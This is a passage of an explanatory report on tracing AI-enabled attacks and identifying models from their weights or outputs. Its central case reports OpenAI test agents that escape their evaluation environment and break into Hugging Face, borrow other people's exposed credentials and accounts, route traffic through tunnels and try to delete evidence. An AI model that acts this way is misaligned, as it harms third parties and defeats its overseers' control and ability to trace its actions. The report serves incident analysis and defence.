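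Vultr's billing records might have been a better lead, assuming the attacker had rented that server and not hijacked it too. The attacker had also used the agents for personal business. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that the logs contained work on a résumé and job applications, and TechRadar says the researchers found numerous pieces of evidence of the attacker's identity and location. The same files held the developer's old sessions, so anyone relying on a résumé would have to check that it wasn't the developer's. Each session's date and server would help with that.

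Other attackers have left a whole server open without revealing their names. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server from which someone used Claude Code to help with mass break-ins, more than 900 of them successful. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports that the server held over 13,000 files, but identifies its operator only as "an unnamed threat actor".

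The contents of one server can lead to another. The security company CloudSEK examined an archived copy of an attacker's home folder, which had been open to the public. The folder contained the SSH host key of a second server, an identifier that a server presents to connecting computers, which save a copy. CloudSEK also found the results of a scan that the attacker had run on the second server, and about 800 lines of related gateway logs. It calls the three pieces of evidence independent, but they all came from the same machine, so a false trail planted there could have affected all of them. The second server gives investigators another hosting account to ask about. All CloudSEK could say about the operator was that they spoke Chinese and were after money.

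These finds may become more common. McCarthy and Ramati say that ARTEX originally left its control panel open to the internet by default, often with the default password, and many of its users never changed this. In one case, Wiz used an operator's leaked logs to see both sides of an attack. But every such case depends on a mistake, so the published ones probably overrepresent careless attackers.

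### Anthropic's case against three laboratories

A model provider faces a different problem when one customer uses thousands of accounts to hide its activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, the laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

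The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many of them may have looked unremarkable on their own. Anthropic had to link the accounts to one another and then identify who was behind them. For all three laboratories, it compared IP addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (information about a request other than the prompt itself). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The table below gives the details Anthropic published for each laboratory.

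| Laboratory | Exchanges | Signals | Whom Anthropic says it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods across accounts; request metadata | Specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff | Senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product roadmap | The company |

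The amount of traffic seems to have had little effect on how precisely Anthropic could identify the source. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, although those accounts produced less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign, which had by far the most traffic, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

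The laboratories got their access through resellers, which makes some of these signals harder to interpret. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that run large networks of fraudulent accounts on its API and on other companies' cloud platforms, and replace each account it bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

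Two accounts in such a network might share a payment method or an IP address because the same reseller set them up. Shared payments are therefore good evidence of a common reseller, but weaker evidence of a common customer. A reseller could also have caused a sudden switch to a new model by moving all its customers at once. Metadata that matches a laboratory's staff is harder to explain this way, because a reseller has no obvious reason to add it. That makes it the most important evidence in the DeepSeek and Moonshot cases.

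Outsiders can't check these attributions, however. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three, but its post contains no IP addresses, account records or metadata, and the one prompt it prints is an approximation. Anthropic doesn't explain what in the metadata matched the staff profiles. Evidence that employees used Claude would also not settle whether their employer had told them to, though personal use seems unlikely to produce millions of exchanges on a few narrow skills. The post includes no response from any of the three laboratories. Anthropic competes with them and uses the case to argue for controls on chip exports, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Anthropic says it is sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, who are better placed to judge.

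### Who gets identified

Anthropic's reports differ in how far they trace an attack. In November 2025 the company disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that used Claude Code and that Anthropic linked to China. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it included no indicators of compromise, which are addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that victims could look for in their own logs. By contrast, Microsoft's report on the internet provider includes addresses that others can check but does not name a culprit.

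A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported on an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. Its description of "the actor" draws on the user's sessions with Claude, in which the user wanted money and told Claude to reply in a language other than English. These details rule out some people, but a great many would still fit.

A provider may publicly identify a company, a country or only a type of person. In the distillation case, Anthropic says it knows which researchers were involved, but it named only the laboratories. A provider may well know more than it publishes, particularly if the police are involved. Companies also choose which cases to write about, so these reports don't show how often investigations succeed.

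### Attacks that leave no model provider's log

All the provider-side evidence above exists because the attacker sent requests to a model hosted by someone else. If attackers download open weights and run them on their own machine, the prompts never leave it, so the company that trained the model has no account, API key or request log for them.

According to SonicWall, the PromptLock ransomware sends its prompts to gpt-oss:20b, an open model from OpenAI, through an interface compatible with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. If the model ran on the attacker's machine, OpenAI would have no record of the requests. Cybersecurity News reports that PromptLock was a research project and not a real attack, but criminals know about this advantage of self-hosting. Check Point Research found forum users recommending self-hosted open models to avoid monitoring.

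Tracing depends on where the model runs, not on whether its weights are public. If the attacker uses an open model through a hosting service, that service may keep the same kinds of logs as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the attacker runs it on rented processors, the compute provider has its usual customer records, but normally not the prompts. If the attacker runs it on a home computer, the prompts may exist only in local files, which investigators can't get until they have found the suspect by other means.

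The attacker still has to connect to the victim, and may need servers to control the malware or store stolen data. Investigators can use tool signatures and addresses in the victim's logs whichever model the attacker used. Microsoft found the CyberStrikeAI control panel through the compromised machines' network traffic, without any model provider's records. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, the rental records for a server hosting such a panel may be the only account records.

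## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was running the models itself, so no other model provider had a log of the agents' requests. For a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had a long record of the intruder's actions but didn't know who the intruder was.

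### From the intrusion to the match

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced the break-in on 16 July. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events and analysed them with its own AI agents in hours instead of days. The company could reconstruct the order of events and list the credentials that the intruder had touched, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack. It thought the model could be a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one with no restrictions. The attacker's software seemed to be based on a framework for security research, which was consistent with many possible operators. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement.

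OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, according to a technical report OpenAI published afterwards, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, but still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

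OpenAI's investigators then found that the agents had been storing files in an account on an outside platform, whose owner the report calls "Organization 1". On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack from this reply, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

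Luck played a large part in the tracing. The 19 July alert came six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended, and OpenAI says the activity that triggered it had not contributed to the break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection. It had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to another ExploitGym run, but the response team advised that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

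OpenAI announced that its security team had found the activity internally. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general say that OpenAI recognised its responsibility only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. These accounts can both be true, because OpenAI found the activity on its own network but needed Hugging Face's information to work out what else the agents had done.

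### The three matches

The first match was the pair of credentials. From this, OpenAI concluded only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. That caution was sensible, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places, where another intruder could have found them too.

The second match was a hostname, the network name of a server. Hugging Face told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server, which supplied software to the test systems. Only this match, of the three, pointed to OpenAI by itself. However, a hostname among an intruder's files may belong to another target. The agents had also attacked this server, so Hugging Face could reasonably have taken OpenAI for a fellow victim.

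The third match was the storage account at Organization 1, which appeared in both investigations. The account belonged to a user whose credential was already public, and the agents used the account from 9 to 13 July. Someone else could have found the same credential, but would have had no obvious reason to use the account for material from Hugging Face in the same few days.

The matches are not fully independent, because OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials in files from that same account. But for the matches to be a coincidence, a second intruder would need to have had the same stolen credentials and the same borrowed account, and to have left traces that included OpenAI's server. OpenAI could then check its own records of the tests.

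Hugging Face later found more direct evidence. While stopping the intrusion, it had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server they were using as a base. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and matched them with its own platform logs. Some of the actions were submissions to the evaluation, which ties the break-in to a test of an AI model and not just to a shared set of credentials.

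This attribution is easier to trust than Anthropic's case against the three Chinese laboratories, in which Anthropic held nearly all the evidence. Hugging Face and OpenAI had separate records that agreed, and OpenAI admitted responsibility even though doing so was against its interest.

### The wrong account holders

The agents' base was on Modal, a compute provider, in an account unconnected to OpenAI. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, a customer had put an application online that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The agents' commands ran inside that customer's container, an isolated area for one customer's software, and Modal says its platform was not compromised. If investigators had asked Modal who was paying for the machine, they would have got the name of a careless customer who had no part in the attack.

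Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 29 July, citing an unnamed source, that the application was tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. That could have suggested that the creators of the test had helped to run it. The next day, Hugging Face corrected its published timeline. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, explains that an unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym. The application exposed an entry point that the real CyberGym software doesn't have. Neither the people who maintain ExploitGym nor their servers were involved in OpenAI's test. A program's label is no better evidence of who runs it than the name of an attack tool such as ARTEX.

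Hugging Face also corrected the duration of the recovered campaign to about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face. An investigator who asked Modal only for logs from 11 July onwards would therefore have missed the first two days.

Other accounts would have misled investigators in the same way. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident. The models used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two. The agents also found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. If agents used any of these, Hugging Face's audit logs would have attributed their actions to the users.

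### What the agents left in public

In September, eight researchers found that the agents had also left evidence on the open web. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* explains that three of the researchers worked at Parse, a startup whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June. They learned of this on 11 September and began looking for other traces. In the records of a web-scanning tool, they found about a dozen links from a public link shortener, a service that replaces long web addresses with short ones. Each link led to a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link.

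When the researchers joined the fragments, they got a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. In a second chain of links, they found a mention of OpenAI's internal package server. They checked millions of links from the period of the attack and, over about two weeks, decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched material from its own investigation. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

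So outsiders could find evidence naming OpenAI's server without access to either company's logs, but the links are better evidence for checking the attribution than for making it. By September everyone knew that OpenAI was responsible, and the researchers started from another incident involving its agents. In mid-July, an investigator would have had to pick these links out of millions without knowing that OpenAI's server was significant, and the hostname would have been as ambiguous as it was in Hugging Face's files.

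The researchers also found that the agents had tried to delete evidence of their work. If the investigation had begun two months later, investigators might have found less on the services where the agents succeeded.

### The states' demands for records

In a letter on 3 August, the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. The first covered everything about the intrusion, including the agents' use of other accounts and services. Others covered the unreleased model, earlier unauthorised intrusions, and staff who knew about any of these subjects. The attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face court penalties if there was a lawsuit and it had failed to preserve the material. The letter did not require OpenAI to hand anything over.

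Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena under its consumer protection law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including one for the identity of every account, credential, service, device and computer system involved in the intrusion. A full answer would presumably reveal the name of Organization 1. If any documents no longer exist, OpenAI has to say who destroyed them, when and why. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by CNN in KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026), said the company was conducting a review with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities.

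California opened its own investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 1 October the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in.

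OpenAI had already named itself, so none of these demands helped to identify it. Alabama even defined the intrusion by referring to the two companies' published accounts. The states were trying to establish responsibility, the last step in tracing the intrusion. Alabama asked OpenAI to identify every employee involved in the intrusion or the testing that led to it, and every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. A prosecutor would have to address intent, since OpenAI says the models' actions were unintended.

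### Could investigators have found OpenAI without its help?

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which can compel companies to produce records. The table shows where the main records might have led if OpenAI had never made the connection or had not disclosed it. Several of these logs are optional and may never have existed.

| Records | Whom they would have identified first | Possible route to OpenAI |
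|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own logs | Users with exposed credentials | The package server's hostname |
| Modal's customer records | The customer with the open application | That customer's own logs |
| Connection logs for the application | Whoever owned the connecting addresses | An OpenAI address, if the agents connected directly |
| Organization 1's access logs | The user with the exposed credential | Addresses that stored or fetched files |
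| Link shortener's logs | Possibly another public web service | Code that mentioned the package server |
| Records of OpenAI's cloud provider | OpenAI | Confirmation of who was using an address |

Organization 1's logs were probably the best lead. OpenAI's package server had fetched files from the storage account, so a complete access log should have contained the address of the server or of a gateway in front of it. The company that owned the address could then have identified OpenAI as its customer. Modal's connection logs might also have led to OpenAI, but the agents sent some traffic through temporary tunnels and public web tools, which would have hidden its source.

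Investigators could therefore probably have traced the activity to OpenAI, though more slowly. Establishing OpenAI's role would have been harder, because an OpenAI server downloading files from an account full of stolen data could have been another of the intruder's victims. To settle that, investigators would have needed OpenAI's own records of the ExploitGym runs, which showed which models were active and what task they had. Its cloud provider's bills would have been little use, because a few days of testing would hardly stand out among the costs of a company that trains frontier models.

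Verified customer identities would have helped very little. If Modal and Organization 1 had checked every customer's passport, investigators would have had reliable names for two people whose services the agents had misused. They might have contacted the Modal customer sooner and asked for any logs. OpenAI's cloud provider presumably already knew who OpenAI was, so the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed for the largest compute customers would have added nothing there.

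Identity checks would have mattered more if the operator had rented its servers under a false name. The address in Organization 1's logs would then have led to an account with invented details, and the investigation could have ended there. Schneier thinks the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face would have had much the same evidence in that case, but the operator might not have called to ask it to cancel the stolen credentials.

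## Identifying a harmful or leaked model from its weights and outputs

Investigators who have a model file need to identify the model before they can look for whoever made or leaked it. A harmful model on a sharing site may be a retrained version of a well-known open model, while a file circulating on a message board may be a company's unreleased work. These cases call for different records. Sometimes investigators have only a website that runs the model, and they have to work from the model's replies.

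### File hashes

The quickest check is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, two different files will practically never share one, so a match shows that two files are the same even if their names differ. Mistral could use hashes to check whether any files the seller had not edited in the code on sale in September 2026 came from the leak in May. Investigators can also search for other uploads with the same hash and find the earliest, which may lead to the original uploader.

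But a hash identifies only exact copies. If someone changes one weight out of 70 billion, or saves the same weights in another format, the hash will be completely different. The repackagers that 10a Labs counted publish compressed copies, none of which would match the original. A failed match is therefore almost no evidence that two models are unrelated.

### Comparing the weights

A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. The most reliable ones compare weights directly, which works because training starts from random numbers and never completely erases them. Two developers who each train a model from scratch will end up with different weights even if they use the same data, whereas fine-tuning an existing model usually changes its weights only slightly.

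Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) present a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. It tries to reject the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that run side by side. Their order doesn't affect the model's output, so in independently trained models, similar units would share a position only by chance.

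The test takes a table of weights from the same layer of each model, with one row per unit. It pairs each row in one table with a similar row in the other, using every row once. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, unit 1 will usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. The statistic is the Spearman rank correlation between the two orders:

r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, each d is 0 and r is 1. For unrelated models, r should be close to 0. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true, and combines the p-values from all layers.

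Zhu and colleagues tested this method on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. When they compared Llama 2 with four models of separate origin, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.60. The p-values are exact if the developer trained in the usual way, so an investigator can choose the false-positive rate. A threshold of 0.001 would wrongly link about one in 1,000 unrelated pairs.

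The test still worked on Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Llama 2 itself received. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, the test classified them as unrelated at every stage, so similarity without shared descent didn't produce a match.

Someone can hide a model's origin from this version by shuffling the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its replies. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another version that pairs the two models' hidden units twice, using two sets of internal signals that a shuffle should rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as exact p-values would be. It still detected the relationship when the researchers replaced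 any one of a model's 32 main processing blocks with a newly trained one.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a different method, MDIR. A model's embedding table gives each token a list of numbers. MDIR looks for the rotation that best lines up one model's table with another's, then calculates how likely such a good fit would be by chance. The table below compares MDIR with four earlier methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models with known origins.

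| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How training signals respond to altered inputs | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Directions of the weights | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Fit between the embedding tables | 100% | 100% |

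The methods differ more than the accuracy column shows. If an investigator can accept only one false accusation per 100 unrelated pairs, the Gradient method misses more than 60% of related pairs.

MDIR can produce p-values such as 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. These rule out chance, but the result could still come from a mislabelled download or a mistake in the code, either of which is far more likely than one in 10⁴⁷⁵⁰. An investigator should download both models again and repeat the test before accusing anyone.

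### What survives changes to the model

The person who altered a model may have trained it further, compressed it, removed parts of it or combined it with another model. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports weight comparisons on GPT-2 models after several of these changes, using a score that is close to 1 when one model descends from another. The score stayed at 0.996 or higher after compression and after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on. Full fine-tuning and pruning (removing some of the weights) lowered it, but never below 0.855.

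Larger changes can leave clear traces too. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhang and Goldstein still found a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ for the pair. They also found an unmistakable link after upcycling, in which a developer expands a model into a larger one with several sets of weights, called experts, and trains it further.

In another experiment, they threw away a small Qwen model's embedding table and retrained the model with a different tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. MDIR found no significant match after 1.64 billion tokens of training, but the match had returned after 3.28 billion, presumably because the new table had to work with the model's old layers. Adding random noise as large as the weights themselves to the table barely weakened the match, though it cut the model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing.

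These results may overstate how well fingerprints survive further training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that existing fingerprints became unreliable after further training on very different data, such as computer code instead of web text. In its experiments, the older methods largely tracked the models' training data rather than their origin. The paper's own method identified the right parent model in both cases it describes.

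Merging is harder, because a merged model has several parents. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. If y is a sample of weights from the merged model and x₁, x₂ and so on are samples from the same positions in the parents, then:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

The α values, the proportions in the recipe, are hard to calculate directly because the parents are usually nearly identical fine-tunes of one base model. Bin Adil and Aamir require the proportions to add up to 1, which lets them subtract the base and work with what each parent changed. These changes tend to be quite different from one another. For one merge with a published recipe, they recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

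Their tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model and takes about two minutes on a laptop. They tested it on 15 models from Hugging Face, each against eight possible parents. It identified all 13 related pairs and flagged none of the 107 unrelated ones. That is encouraging, but a test this small can't rule out a false-match rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, checking a model against all 37 base models in the tool's database would produce about one false match on average. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so the tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak.

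A weight test cannot detect distillation. The student model starts from its own random weights and learns only from the teacher's answers, so the two models share no weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, distilled models scored about 0.002 although their answers had moved closer to the teacher's. A weight test could therefore neither prove nor disprove Anthropic's allegations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

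### Testing a model through its replies

If a harmful model is available only through a website, investigators can send it prompts but can't examine its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. It needs no access to anyone's training data. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, and records the first token of each reply. The statistic is the share of prompts on which two models give the same token:

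μ = matching replies ÷ prompts

The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with a control model. The tester has to reject this for every control, using stricter thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons.

Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 45% of prompts and the closest control on 40%. With 300 prompts, this gap could easily be luck (p is about 0.11). With 3,000, p falls to about 0.00004, which is low enough even with ten controls.

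Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters each. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of all real relationships. Using more prompts uncovered more real relationships but also produced more false positives, because the test began to detect faint similarities between unrelated models. When the tester checked for one specific suspected parent, almost every reported match was correct.

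The test's reliability depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, 55% of the relationships it reported were real on one set of models, and fewer than 10% on a more varied set. If the suspect model writes computer code and none of the controls do, any coding model may look like its parent. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but the operator of a criminal service might well alter the model's replies to make it harder to identify.

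Another test, from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses the order of a model's training data. Models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Because developers normally shuffle their data, a model carries a faint record of a random order that no unrelated model should share. The test is named after the palimpsest, a reused parchment on which traces of older writing remain.

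The test's null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's shuffled training run. The statistic is the rank correlation between the probability the suspect gives each training example and that example's position in the run. The tester needs the training data in the order used for training, and either token probabilities from the suspect or enough replies to estimate them.

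The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of examples. Its strength is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of examples:

0.01 × √10,000 = 1

0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10

A result of 1 is unremarkable. A result of 10 would occur by chance about once in 10²³ tries.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, and this loss of quality partly explains why the test missed them. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of Pythia 2.8B "deduped", a popular research model that seems to have been trained on the original dataset rather than the version with duplicates removed.

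For most commercial models, only the developer has the training order, so an investigator who suspected that a criminal chatbot ran on Llama would need Meta's help. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result.

Sometimes the only evidence is text, such as a batch of scam emails. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two methods for such cases. One looks for phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. The other can work with a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to retrain part of the original model several times. In experiments with very small models, the second method stopped working once the model had been fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training used. A few emails from a fine-tuned model are therefore unlikely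 to be enough to identify it.

Comparing two models' replies can give a misleading picture of whether one was derived from the other. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's output differed more from that of its parent, Llama 2, than the output of two unrelated models did. Separately trained models can also give similar replies if their developers use similar data, or if one developer distils the other's model. So if two models' replies match closely but their weights don't, distillation or similar training data is a better explanation than stolen weights.

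### Marks that developers insert

A developer can make a model easier to identify by marking it before release. The simplest method is to train the model to give a secret reply to a secret question. Anyone who later asks that question, even through a website, can see whether the model gives the reply.

A model can pick up such a mark by accident. In 2024 people noticed that the model Llama3-V could read oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing that hardly any model would have learned. Another project's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, had the same skill, and Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of it.

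Fine-tuning can easily remove simple marks. *KinGuard* (2026) tested two older kinds by fine-tuning marked models with LoRA on ordinary question-and-answer datasets. One kind disappeared and the other became unreliable. Merging the marked model with one trained for mathematics also quickly erased both. The paper's own method teaches the model a body of invented knowledge instead of a single secret reply, and developers could still detect this mark nearly every time after the same merges.

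*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports similar success with a method called SIMPRINT, which hides a coded pattern in a model's replies. The researchers merged marked models with other fine-tuned models, with the marked model contributing only 40% of each merged model. They recovered the mark every time, across three base models and four merging methods.

Marks can now survive the changes people commonly make to open models. Someone who knows how a mark works could still try to remove it, and marks can't help identify the many models already in circulation without one.

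### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model from Alibaba.

The accusation rested on a simple weight comparison, which Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. Attention weights control which earlier words a model draws on, and each layer has four tables of them. For each table, the researchers calculated how widely the weights were spread, using the standard deviation. This gave four curves per model, with one point per layer. They then measured how closely Pangu's curves followed Qwen's:

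(0.867 + 0.928 + 0.939 + 0.973) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.927

Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models with known histories. These models' curves stayed very similar after fine-tuning, and after Alibaba upcycled one of its own models in the way the researchers believed Huawei had upcycled Qwen.

Some evidence came from outside the weights. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published code still contained a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team. According to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), Chinese media also reported a former employee's claim that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen.

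Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Its research division, Noah's Ark Lab, said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab described Pangu as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards in doing so.

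That could explain the copyright notice. Anyone can use Qwen's open code to train a new model from random weights, so copied code doesn't show that Huawei copied the weights too.

The correlation is harder to dismiss. HonestAGI used the PDF method in the table above, which found 99.2% of related models at a false-positive rate of 1%. But each curve has only a few dozen points, one for each layer, far fewer than the thousands of hidden units per layer in Zhu and colleagues' test. Some pairs of models within the Qwen family also had correlations of about 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to shared methods and infrastructure. If shared methods can produce a score that high, 0.927 is less striking, although Huawei and Alibaba would have had to train their models in remarkably similar ways to reach it without copying.

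HonestAGI's credibility is also in doubt. zhangxinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and The Decoder reports that someone deleted the analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. Neither fact affects the calculation, which anyone with the two sets of weights can repeat. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could do so at the time. When Zhang and Goldstein later tested Pangu, they listed it among models "of unclear origin".

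The weights make it likely that the two models are related, but the published evidence does not prove it. Huawei could best help settle the question by showing early checkpoints from Pangu's training, with proof that they came from that run.

### From the parent model to the person

Even a perfect test would identify only the parent model. A popular open model has thousands of derivatives, and anyone who downloaded the parent could have made the harmful one. Public records of who made each model are also poor. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and they cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent.

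The tests may not even identify the immediate parent. Rejecting Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis shows that two models are related, but they could be parent and child or two fine-tunes of the same base. Zhang and Goldstein say that MDIR can't yet tell which of two relatives is closer to a third model. The newer method in *Who Built This Model?* (2026) aims to separate models that share a base from those that only belong to the same series. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of possible relatives that should include all the true ones at a chosen level of confidence, which is more useful to an investigator than a single name that may be wrong.

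Identifying a harmful model's parent helps investigators much more when few people have downloaded the parent. If the model descends from a fine-tune that only 40 people ever downloaded, investigators could check all 40, provided the site recorded who they were. A merge can also narrow the search. Suppose 2,000 accounts downloaded one of the merged models and 3,000 downloaded another, but only 15 downloaded both. Investigators could start with those 15, although the maker might have used two accounts or received a file from a friend.

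Weight tests could also link anonymous accounts to each other. If two accounts publish harmful models that share weight changes found in no public model, both probably had access to the same private file. One person may run both accounts, or two people may be working together. Such links would help trace the makers in 10a Labs' catalogue who had published just one model under each name, because a mistake that exposes the owner of one account could also identify the owner of the other.

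### Finding the source of leaked weights

When a model leaks, the developer usually recognises it and needs to find out whose copy was shared. Meta faced this problem when LLaMA leaked in 2023. The company knew which researchers it had approved, but if they all received identical files, nothing in the leaked copy could show which of them had shared it. The person responsible does not appear to have been publicly identified.

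A developer can find out whose copy of a model leaked by putting a distinct code into each recipient's copy, using small changes to the weights or a trained-in pattern of replies. The developer keeps a private list of who received which code. If a copy leaks, the developer reads its code and looks it up on the list.

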